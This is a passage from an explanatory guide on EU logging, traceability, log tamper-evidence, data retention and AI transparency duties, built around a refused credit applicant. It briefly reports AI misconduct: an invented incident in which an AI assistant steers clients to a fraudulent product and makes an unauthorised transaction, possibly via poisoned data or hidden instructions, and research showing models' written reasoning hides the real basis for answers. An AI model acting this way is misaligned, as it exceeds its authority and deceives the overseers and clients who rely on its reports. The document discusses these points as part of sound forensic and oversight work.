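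The draft requires providers to choose a level of traceability according to the harm that could occur. If the harm is irreversible, they must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it. A provider that took this seriously might decide that six months is too short to keep logs of a refusal that led to further refusals elsewhere.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the earlier public draft of the international standard, lists possible parts of a log entry: a timestamp, the component that wrote the entry, the type of event, its severity and the data. The provider selects which events to log according to risk and must justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It need only make related entries traceable to each other where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the purpose and technically feasible. According to the introduction, developers "cannot fully know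 what is important to log until the system is running", so the provider has good reason to review the list of events after the first few months of use.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association of electrical engineers, shows that much of the information required by that draft concerns errors: error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. The refusal the woman received wasn't an error in this sense, since the software did what its makers intended. But the draft also lists users' requests and their outcomes among the events that can trigger an entry, so a supplier that regards wrong refusals as a risk has a basis for logging each one.

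### A log entry for the refused applicant

Suppose the operator refuses the woman on 16 May 2028, using a version of the scoring system that the supplier first sold that January. The following entry would let an investigator reconstruct the refusal.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application reference | 731904, used by both companies | Which entries belong to this refusal? | The link between the supplier's log and the operator's |
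| Time | 16 May 2028, 09:41:07 UTC | Which data and settings were current? | Whether a correction to her file came before or after the refusal |
| Model version | Scoring system 4.2, with the identifier of the exact model file | Which model scored her? | The ability to rerun the right model |
| Inputs | Reference to a fixed copy of her 40 inputs | What information did the model have about her? | The ability to tell a mistake in her data from a fault in the model |
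| Score | 412 | What did the model return? | A figure to compare with the rerun |
| Threshold | 430, in force since 1 May | Why did 412 lead to a refusal? | How far she fell short, which was 18 points |
| Human reviewer | None | Did a person take part? | Evidence on whether this was an automated decision |
| Outcome | Refused; letter sent at 09:41:09 | What did the operator do? | Proof that the score had any effect on her |

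The supplier's system can record the time, model version, inputs and score, but only the operator's software can record the threshold, the reviewer and the outcome. An operator that relies on the supplier's log will have none of these last three. A shared application reference in both logs takes almost no effort to add, and without it an investigator would have to match 20,000 entries a month by time and score.

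Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, uses a fraud case to explain why the score and the threshold should be logged together. A payment receives a fraud score of 0.72, just below the 0.75 at which staff would review it, and later proves fraudulent. The model may have scored it wrongly, or the threshold may have been wrong for that type of payment. Often one team manages the model and another manages the rules, and each has its own log and retention period, so an investigator may find only part of the evidence.

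The log entry can contain the inputs or a reference to them. A reference avoids making another copy of her personal data but, like a lineage link, it has to lead to a fixed version. Otherwise, if the supplier corrects a payment on 20 May, an investigator who reruns the model in June will get a score that the operator never received.

When someone took part in the decision, the reviewer field needs more than a name. Solozobov concedes that a log can't show whether a review was real or ceremonial, but it can provide clues if it records when the reviewer opened the case, what was on the screen, and whether the reviewer changed the result and why. For example, the recorded times could show that an employee confirmed 300 refusals in 20 minutes, an average of four seconds each.

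With all eight fields and an archived copy of the model, the investigator can check the entry by rerunning version 4.2. A result of 412 would confirm the recorded score, but not that her payment history was correct or that the supplier was right to use it. Solozobov likewise distinguishes replaying a decision from judging whether the process behind it was appropriate. To judge the process, the investigator also needs the lineage records and the technical documentation. Turning the entry into an explanation the woman could use takes further work.

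Changes to settings and failures to act are worth logging as well as decisions. When someone at the operator raises the threshold from 420 to 430, the log should record the old and new values, the time, the person and the authority for the change. If the supplier's service stops responding and the operator's software refuses applicants by default, a log of scores alone would miss those refusals. CEN's draft counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event. The operator's software should therefore record "no score received" and the rule it applied instead.

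### How much space the logs take

The operator decides 120,000 applications in six months. An entry with the eight fields and a copy of the 40 inputs might take 4 kilobytes, so six months of entries would take about 480 megabytes. Ten years of entries would take 9.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

A language-model agent produces a much longer log. An agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal in several steps, choosing which tools to use, such as a database search or another company's service. Its full log includes the instructions, the documents it retrieved, each tool's output and everything the model wrote. If the log for each application takes up 200 kilobytes, roughly the length of a 30,000-word report, six months of logs would take up about 24 gigabytes and ten years about 480 gigabytes.

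Storing 200 kilobytes about one applicant isn't expensive, so cost is a poor reason for not logging decisions. A better reason to limit logging is that those records may include her letters, her identity document and details about her family, all of which the operator must protect and eventually delete.

### Why agents are harder to reconstruct

Suppose the operator replaces its simple software with an agent that reads the application, looks up the applicant's payment history, obtains the supplier's score, consults the company's credit policy and recommends a decision. A search by name and address might return the file of the woman's sister. The model summarises that file as "two defaults", and two steps later it recommends refusal for that reason. Every entry in the log shows a successful operation. To find the mistake, an investigator has to know which later step used the search result.

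Solozobov calls this decision diffusion, and compares agents with simpler systems by counting how many of six kinds of evidence each would provide, including the logic of the decision, any human override and the order of events. Rule-based software fully provides five of the six, and agents fully provide none. These scores come from Solozobov's own analysis, not from tests of working systems. The score of zero seems too pessimistic when an operator runs the agent on its own servers, because the operator can at least record the steps in order.

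The evidence about an incident is often spread across several companies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, a malicious instruction hidden in a text, a model update or a weak check on transactions. The firm has the prompts, documents and tool records but can't inspect the model. The model's provider can examine the model and its training data. An outside regulator may start with only the harmful outputs, and its conclusion will be less certain unless the firm and the provider cooperate.

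*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with developers and compliance staff at a bank on a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. The firm that builds such a system must comply with the high-risk rules, but even before anything goes wrong, it may be unable to get the technical information it needs to prove that it does. For logs, a contract can reduce this problem by requiring every company to record the same application reference and by listing which company holds which logs.

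Rerunning the same input works for a credit model but is unreliable for a language model. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, who sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at the setting that should make it always choose the most likely next word. They got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to differ at the 103rd. This happened because the servers grouped requests differently as their load changed, which slightly altered the arithmetic. After the researchers corrected for this, all 1,000 answers were the same. An operator that uses another company's model can't make that correction itself, and the provider may replace the model without telling the operator.

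Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but this text may not give the real reason for a decision. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. In the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages are no guide to current ones, but an operator shouldn't assume that the problem has disappeared. If the agent writes that the woman has a "short credit history", its decision may still have depended on her postcode. The log should include the agent's text, labelled as model output, and record the rule that the operator applied separately.

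### Records that could serve as evidence

Several proposals from 2026 set out what a log would need to contain for a court or regulator to rely on it, but so far they rest mostly on argument.

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a record can settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether a human was able to intervene, only if it classifies events in terms that matter legally and records the relevant relations between them. For example, the record would mark a file as personal data and show that a message contained information from that file. A basic log shows that an AI agent issued a refusal at 09:41 and had permission to do so, but not whether an employee had the authority and time to stop it.

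In a second case, one agent in a bank reads confidential documents about a takeover, and another sends a message to the trading desk. Both have permission to do so. The bank has broken its rules only if information from the documents reached the message. Separate log entries for the two actions can't establish whether that happened, even if technical safeguards prove that nobody has altered them.

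Investigators can't use a log to answer a question about something it doesn't contain, but they also have contracts, staff rotas and witnesses, so it is less clear how much this matters in practice. Janssen has planned an experiment to help test this. Three panels of experts would examine the same cases, one with a basic log, one with a log that also links events, and one with a log that links and classifies them. If the first panel did as well as the third, the theory would be wrong or trivial. Janssen has not reported any results.

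Mahale asks which step in an agent's work caused the outcome, and has tested an answer on a simulated agent with four steps. Two steps have no influence on the outcome. The other two are a retrieval step, which produces a 0 or a 1 at random, and a final tool call, which copies this value nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two values. In the run Mahale examines, both are 1, so the outcome is 1.

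An investigator who has only a list of the steps might change one of them, let the agent continue from there, and repeat this many times to measure how the average outcome changes. Changing the first step, which has no influence, also makes the retrieval after it run again and produce a new random value, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Changing the retrieval itself has the same result, so she can't use this test to distinguish a step that did nothing from the one that mattered most.

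If the log preserved the random draws, she can repeat the later steps with the same draws as in the original run. Changing the first step now has no effect, while changing the retrieval still lowers the average by 0.5. Even with this better test, a measured effect of zero doesn't prove that a component had no influence. In the one run in ten where the tool call reverses the retrieved value, changing the retrieval raises one half of the average and lowers the other by the same amount, so the measured effect is zero even though the retrieval influenced the result.

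The choice of method can also determine who gets the blame. An earlier method by Jaineet Shah picks the last step that still had a measurable effect, which is where the outcome became fixed. Mahale's method picks the step that made the difference. In 60 simulated runs, Shah's method picked the tool call every time, while Mahale's picked the retrieval in 52. If one company supplied the retrieval and another the tool, each would prefer the method that picks the other's step.

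These results are sound, but they concern a very simple invented system. They prove that a log without the random draws can mislead an investigator, but they don't show how often that would happen with a real agent. Mahale designed an experiment on a working system and published the plan, but had no suitable system to run it on.

From this analysis Mahale derives twelve requirements for logs, grouped into levels that build on each other:

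| Level | What the record contains | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Events that the provider chose under Article 12, and the technical documentation | Monitor the system as a whole |
| 1 | The order and type of each step, its inputs and outputs, and a fixed rule for the final outcome | Follow the steps that led to one refusal |
| 2 | Random draws, the model's probabilities for each possible output, exact software and hardware, outside data as the agent read them, and which tools are safe to run again | Change one step and measure the effect |
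| 3 | Logs kept as long as the technical documentation, a list of who holds which part, and rules for reporting uncertain results | Defend the finding against a challenge |

According to Mahale, most existing monitoring tools already reach level 1. Level 2 is much more demanding. Developers can easily record the random draws if they plan for it, but they cannot add them afterwards. The model's probabilities take up far more storage. A language model may choose each token from 100,000 possibilities. At two bytes per probability, each token would need 200 kilobytes, as much as the agent's entire trace in the earlier estimate. If the agent wrote 2,000 tokens per application, six months of applications would take 48 terabytes. A developer can save space by storing a summary of the probabilities, or by omitting them and accepting less precise results.

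No provider has yet tried to meet these requirements, and a company that rents its model usually can't obtain everything that level 2 needs. Level 1 is realistic, and its fixed rule for deciding the outcome would solve much of the phone operator's problem. The agent could collect documents and fill in missing details, while ordinary software compared the supplier's score with the threshold and made the decision. The refused applicant's entry would then have the same eight fields as before, and investigators would need the agent's longer trace only to see how it had gathered the inputs.

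## Protecting the log and the people recorded in it

The refused applicant's log entry is useful to an investigator only if nobody has changed it since 16 May. The operator holds the log and may also have the most to lose from what it shows. Suppose the applicant complains in June, and an employee discovers that the threshold on 16 May should have been 400 instead of 430, so her score of 412 should have been enough. With ordinary access to the database, he could change the 412 to 392, and the refusal would look correct under either threshold.

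One of the 100 practitioners surveyed for *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) described colleagues who changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act require logs to be created and kept, but they don't mention protection against alteration. The GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data without prescribing a method. The operator should restrict who can edit the log, but the database administrator may still be able to change it. Cryptography lets an outsider detect a change even if the administrator made it.

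### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. A widely used one, SHA-256, always produces 32 bytes, whether the input is one log entry or a whole film. The same input gives the same hash, and changing 412 to 392 in an entry gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so if an entry's hash matches the one recorded earlier, that is very strong evidence that the entry is unchanged.

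Storing a hash next to each entry doesn't help much, because the employee can replace both. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before it:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function. In a log of 120,000 entries, which is six months of applications, a change to entry 50,000 changes its hash and every hash after it. The employee can still recompute the 70,001 affected hashes in about a second. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody outside the company already has a copy of a later hash. If the operator sends the last hash of each day to its auditor, the altered chain will not match the auditor's copy.

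The auditor checks the whole chain by recomputing all 120,000 links, starting from the first entry. This takes a computer only seconds, but to check one applicant's entry, the auditor may need everyone else's. The operator can avoid this by chaining hashes of the entries instead of the entries themselves. The auditor then needs up to 3.8 megabytes of hashes.

A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, makes it much easier to check a single entry. The operator's software builds it in three steps:

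1. It hashes each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats the pairing with the results until only one hash, the root, is left.

In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the software hashes A and B together to get AB, hashes C and D together to get CD, and then hashes AB and CD together to get the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives an inspector C, the hash of D, and AB. The inspector, who never sees A, B or D, hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D to get CD, combines CD with AB, and compares the result with the root.

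Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Sixteen levels hold up to 65,536 entries and seventeen hold up to 131,072, so a proof for one of 120,000 entries needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each.

| | Hash chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| What an outsider keeps | The last hash, 32 bytes | The root, 32 bytes |
| What the inspector needs to check one entry | The entry and up to 119,999 others, or their hashes | The entry and 17 hashes |
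| Hashes she computes | Up to 120,000 | 18 |

A hash chain would be good enough for a yearly inspection of the operator's log. A hash tree makes more sense if the operator wants every applicant to be able to check her own entry, because the operator could attach a 544-byte proof to each refusal. With a tree, the operator can also produce a short proof that June's log contains all of May's log unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a public system that records websites' security certificates, uses such trees for billions of certificates.

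*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applied the same structure to a log of what AI agents do on a personal computer. When Zhang altered the third of five entries directly in the database, the proof against the original root failed, as it should. Zhang's program recorded about 400 actions a second, so it could log a month of the operator's applications in under a minute. However, it loaded all the earlier hashes each time it added an entry, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. The operator's six-month log would therefore be too large for this program, although a better-written one could handle it.

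### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that an entry hasn't changed since its root reached someone outside the operator's control. If the operator sends out a root every midnight, an employee still has more than 14 hours to alter an entry from 09:41. A person with full control of the computer could also stop the logging program and rebuild the tree from altered entries. Only an outside copy of the root would reveal this attack, which Zhang explicitly says the system doesn't protect against.

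The operator could also keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to a court. Each log would have a valid root, so the regulator and the court would need to compare roots to discover the deception. Publishing the root would make this comparison easy.

A hash cannot show that an entry was true when it was recorded. Zhang's program records what an agent reports having done, without checking whether the agent did it. If the operator's software lists a human reviewer who never opened the case, the hash tree will preserve that false entry.

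A refusal that the software never logged also leaves no gap in the tree. An inspector needs a count from another source to find missing entries. For example, if the supplier charges per score and its invoice for May lists 20,000 scores, but the operator's log has 19,940 entries with a score, someone has to explain the difference of 60.

### The log as personal data

A score of 412 recorded under application number 731904 is personal data, because the operator can link the application number to the applicant. The name of the employee who reviewed a case is personal data too. The GDPR's limits on collecting, reusing and storing data therefore apply to the log. The applicant can ask for her data to be erased from the log, just as she can from the supplier's training data.

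This seems to conflict with the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, but that minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR sets no period in months, but it allows a company to refuse erasure if the company needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. If the woman asks for erasure in the third month, the operator can probably keep her log entry, but it can't cite the AI Act to keep her details for marketing.

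After six months, the operator needs its own reason to keep the log entries. Its record of processing sets a 12-month retention period for refused applications, which it could justify by how long complaints take to arrive. If the applicant complains in the eleventh month, the operator should keep her entry until the dispute is over and delete the others on schedule.

Many companies probably keep too many records. One respondent told Chappidi and colleagues that the GDPR and other rules "require endless retention of business activity records", which is nearly the opposite of what the GDPR requires for personal data. The researchers also note that organisations may be inclined to log widely at first and narrow the scope once they know what matters. A company that needs such a trial period could delete the extra fields after 30 days.

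Deletion can also make a system harder to hold to account. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it didn't recognise. This protected passers-by but made it harder to assess whether the system treated different groups fairly. The operator could face the same problem if somebody asks in 2031 whether the 2028 model refused too many young applicants. Before it deletes the entries, it could save monthly totals of acceptances and refusals by age group, as long as the groups are large enough to hide individuals.

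### Ways to hold less about each person

The operator has several ways to reduce the risk to applicants without giving up the log.

| Method | What the operator does | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | Logs a pointer to the applicant's 40 inputs instead of the values | Only one copy to protect and delete | Nobody can rerun the decision once that copy is gone |
| Pseudonyms | Replaces names and customer numbers with random codes | Engineers can study the log without seeing who is in it | The entries are still personal data, and unusual details can identify someone |
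| Separate stores | Keeps the log, the inputs and the list of codes in different systems, with different staff | One stolen password exposes only part of the data | More systems to secure, and some staff need access to all of them |
| Deleting the encryption key | Encrypts each applicant's data with her own key and later destroys the key | Makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including backups | Fails if a copy of the key or of the decrypted data survives |
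| Fixed expiry | Has software delete entries after 12 months | Nobody has to remember to do it | Destroys evidence for late complaints |

If the operator used the hash of each six-digit application number as a pseudonym, an attacker could hash all one million possible numbers in about a second and look up the matches. Random codes don't have this weakness. Merkle proofs have a milder version of it, because each proof usually includes the hash of another applicant's entry, and someone who already knew most of that entry could test guesses about the rest. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it.

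Deleting the key also makes erasure compatible with a tamper-evident log. Removing an entry from a chain would make later checks fail, but if the operator hashes the encrypted version of each entry, it can destroy the applicant's key and still prove that the other entries are unchanged. The 120,000 keys take up 3.8 megabytes, so the operator can keep them in one well-guarded system outside the ordinary backups. Whether the remaining encrypted text still counts as personal data depends on whether anyone could realistically decrypt it. Deleting that text as well and keeping only its hash is safer and doesn't affect the proofs for other entries.

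The operator could sensibly keep the score, threshold, model version and outcome under a random code, and the 40 inputs in a separate store under individual keys. Both would expire after 12 months unless there is a complaint. The logging software also needs security updates. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a popular logging tool, exposed many of the systems that relied on it.

### When a court forbids deletion

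A court can order a company to stop deleting data, even if the company has designed its deletion policy carefully. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT, and other news organisations later joined. ChatGPT conversations could show how often the chatbot had reproduced their articles, but OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it.

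The news organisations raised the deletions with the court in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May the judge directed it to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including data that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

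She wanted to find out whether the deleted conversations contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). This was reasonable, since someone who uses a chatbot to get around a paywall might be more likely than others to delete the conversation. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. The law firm Duane Morris explains in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that she thought it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June (TechRepublic, *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*, 2025).

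The order covered free and paid consumer accounts, small-team accounts and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the education version. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also unaffected, because the company had never stored their conversations. On whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand didn't meet its privacy standards.

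In August the judge approved a plan to sample the conversations marked for deletion, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025). The two sides then agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve conversations, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving conversations from accounts linked to almost 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were.

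A European who deleted a conversation on the day of the order may therefore have waited until October for OpenAI to erase it, which normally takes at most 30 days. Users elsewhere waited longer. In late October OpenAI was still storing their April to September data, which only a small legal and security team could access.

Meanwhile the news organisations had demanded a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024. The conversations therefore predated the preservation order, and OpenAI would have had them without that order. The company offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the case. Judge Wang ordered it to remove identifying details and produce the whole sample, and Judge Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI must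 produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. The safeguards were the limit of 20 million, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material.

In March the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predated a filter that stops ChatGPT from repeating protected text. In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright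 Fight*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the plaintiffs were invading the privacy of people unconnected to the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The central question, whether training on the articles was lawful, was still undecided on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

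The parties could probably have avoided much of the harm to users by sampling conversations earlier. The judge asked in January about separating the deleted conversations, but she approved a sampling plan only in August, after OpenAI had preserved three months of deleted conversations. A sample in February might have shown whether these differed from the rest. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* reports that lawyers also suggest limiting who can see preserved data and reviewing the data where it is stored instead of copying it.

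Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, put more of the responsibility on OpenAI. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data", he said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025). The case of customers with zero data retention supports his argument, because no court could order OpenAI to preserve conversations it didn't have.

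The phone operator can't apply this advice to everything. A ChatGPT user often gains little when the company keeps a conversation she has deleted, but the refused applicant can't challenge the decision without a record of it. The operator should therefore cut back on free text, identity documents and long agent traces before it removes any of the eight fields from the decision record. It should also have a legal-hold procedure that preserves the entries relevant to a case while the rest expire on schedule.

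### A hospital that acted on its logs

Logs can also protect the people whose data an organisation holds, by showing which employees viewed that data without a good reason. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes a trial at a large US academic medical centre. From January to July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they weren't treating.

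The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say that the system had identified them, that there was no known work reason for the access, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received nothing. By the end of July, 4 of the warned employees (2%) had accessed a record without authorisation again, compared with 90 of the unwarned ones (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, 313 of which involved the same patient as before. This suggests that most of them were interested in a particular person, such as a relative or a colleague.

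The gap is far too large to be chance, but the trial has several weaknesses:

- It covered one hospital for seven months, and it can't show whether the effect lasted.
- The researchers call the trial nonrandomised but also write that the hospital "randomly selected" the employees it warned. If managers had a say in the selection, the two groups may have differed from the start.
- The paragraph on statistics describes a comparison of Medicaid costs between types of hospital, which seems to come from another study. An error like this raises doubts about how carefully the researchers checked the rest.
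- The monitoring system could count only the violations it detected. A warned employee might have asked a colleague to look instead.
- Nick Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records, so he had a commercial interest in the result.

Prompt warnings very probably reduced repeat offences at this hospital, but other organisations shouldn't expect a 95% reduction. The trial was also bad for patients. To keep the comparison valid, the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, and the unwarned employees kept opening patients' records in the meantime.

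The system logged both groups in the same way, but logging alone didn't stop the unwarned employees from committing 326 further violations. The difference came from an email telling the warned employees that somebody had noticed their violations.

The operator could copy this cheaply. Its software would log every time an employee opens an applicant's file, check whether that employee was assigned an application or complaint from the applicant, and send a message the same evening if not. Someone would have to review the flagged cases, because an employee may have been helping a colleague. The operator would also record much more about its staff than before.

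### Who chooses what the log records

In 1993 the information scholar Philip Agre described how companies reorganise work so that computers can track it, which he called capture. They break the work into units that a computer can record, and employees then have to work in those units. Chappidi and colleagues argue that laws requiring records can have the same effect, which they call accountability capture. The organisation changes how people work in order to produce the records, and people change their behaviour in response to being recorded.

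One of their examples is office attendance. An employer wants evidence for its decisions about staff, so it counts how often they swipe their cards at the door. Some employees respond by "coffee badging", which means swiping in, having a coffee and going home. Amazon reacted by requiring visits of at least two hours, so it also had to record when people left. The data became more detailed but still measured presence in the building, not work.

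What an organisation records can also determine who gets blamed. Suppose the employee who confirmed 300 refusals in 20 minutes was meeting a target of 900 an hour, which her manager had set in an email that nobody linked to the log. An investigator who relies on the log alone will conclude that she was careless, without learning that the target made careful review impossible.

In the survey, 88% of respondents said that people inside their own organisation, most often management, defined what it recorded. Some 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, while 31% named legal and regulatory compliance as a purpose. Only 18% were concerned about the reuse of recorded data.

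Some respondents linked the records to an "Orwellian feeling" or described colleagues who became depressed and less focused. Twenty-three of the 100 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. But some said colleagues had become more careful, and most of those who noticed a change saw it as positive.

These percentages can't be generalised to all companies. The respondents came from an online panel, and most had no more than five years' experience. Many also built or managed the systems, so they may have underestimated how monitoring felt to the people being monitored.

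The hospital trial is a partial answer to this criticism, because monitoring staff protected the patients. Chappidi and colleagues accept that surveillance of employees can be desirable when the stakes are high, as with pilots. The hospital used its log against a specific abuse, under a rule that employees could know in advance. Using the same log to rank nurses by how quickly they close files would be much harder to justify and would be subject to the GDPR's limits on reuse.

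The researchers suggest that organisations consult the people affected, limit the use of accountability records to monitor staff, and regularly check that the recorded categories still describe the work. The phone operator, for example, would need a written rule that review times can be used to investigate disputed refusals but not to set pay. The operator should also log the manager's targets and staffing decisions alongside the reviewer's clicks.

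## Telling people that an AI system is in use

The refused applicant can ask for her log entry only if she knows that a computer made the decision and which company to ask. EU law requires organisations to tell her this without being asked, in several notices that different companies give at different times.

### The privacy notice

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an organisation that collects data from a person must inform her when it collects them. The phone operator must therefore do so on the application form. The notice must explain who the operator is, why it uses her data and on what legal basis, who receives the data, how long the operator keeps them and what rights she has. If the operator makes automated decisions, it must say so, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her. Nobody has scored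 her yet, so the notice can describe the logic only in general terms.

Article 14 covers data that an organisation gets from someone other than the person the data is about. The organisation must also tell that person the categories of data and their source, and it must provide all the required information within one month, or sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data on.

The applicant should therefore have received notices from three companies because of an electricity bill she paid late in 2025. The energy company should have told her that it shares payment histories with the credit scoring supplier. The supplier must give her an Article 14 notice about the file it keeps. The operator must give her an Article 13 notice about the form and an Article 14 notice about the score.

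The supplier is the most likely of the three not to inform people, because it holds files on 2 million people and has never dealt with most of them. Under Article 14, a company need not inform people who already have the information, or whom it could reach only with disproportionate effort. The supplier might argue that the energy company has already told her. That argument fails if the energy company wrote only that it shares data with "selected partners".

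### A weak notice and a good one

The operator could put this above the button that submits the application:

> We may use automated tools, including AI, to process your application, and may share your information with trusted partners. Our privacy policy has the details.

Or it could write this, if the supplier were called Norvane:

> A computer will decide on your application. We will send your name, address, date of birth and bank details to Norvane, whose AI system will give you a credit score. The score depends mostly on whether you paid phone and energy bills on time in the past two years. If it is below our minimum, we will refuse you a contract without an employee looking at your application. Before you apply, you can ask Norvane for a free copy of your file and correct any mistakes. If we refuse you, you can ask for an explanation, tell us what the score left out and ask an employee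 to reconsider. We keep refused applications for 12 months. Our prepaid plans need no credit check.

The first version doesn't mention a decision, and "may" leaves open whether the operator uses AI at all. The applicant doesn't know who the partners are, so she has nobody to write to.

With the second version, she can check her file before anyone scores her. If Norvane has mixed up her address with a previous tenant's, one letter could prevent the refusal. After a refusal, she would need both the correction and a new decision. She could also choose a prepaid plan, or apply anyway, knowing that she can ask for a human review.

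An applicant who learns that the score depends on paying bills can improve it mainly by paying hers, so the company has little reason to worry that this openness helps people cheat. The good version leaves out items that Article 13 requires, such as the legal basis and the data protection officer's contact details. The operator can put those behind a link, as long as the information that affects her choice stays next to the button.

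### Chatbots and generated content

If the applicant goes to the operator's website for help, she may use its chatbot. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The operator built its own chatbot, so it must give this notice itself, no later than the start of the conversation. One line above the first reply is enough. That line can't replace the privacy notice, because it wouldn't tell her that another AI system had scored her.

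Providers of generative systems must also mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This duty applies to systems rather than models, so it also covers companies that build applications on somebody else's model, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. A chatbot's operator probably has to make sure that the chatbot's text is marked, even if the operator rents the language model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

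The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking and labelling. Paul Weiss reports that the Commission found no single marking technique that meets the Act's standards, so providers have to combine several. Metadata, a label stored with the file, can disappear when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark, a pattern in the content itself, survives a screenshot but needs enough content to work.

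John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a way to watermark text in 2023. In a simple version, the generator uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into two halves before it picks each word, and favours one half. A detector that knows the rule counts the favoured words. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 of them, and the probability of reaching 140 by chance is less than one in ten million. In a chatbot reply of 20 words, the same proportion would be 14 favoured words, which ordinary text would reach about once in 17 replies. A watermark therefore can't reliably identify short answers.

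SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* summarises the separate duties that Article 50 places on deployers. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, about systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features, and about AI-generated text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. If the operator's call centre used software to detect anger in callers' voices, it would have to tell the callers. If the operator published an AI-written article on the safety of phone masts, it would have to label the article unless someone had properly reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. Under the draft guidelines, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) reads them, a quick check by an employee would not be enough.

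### Notices to workers and to people subject to high-risk systems

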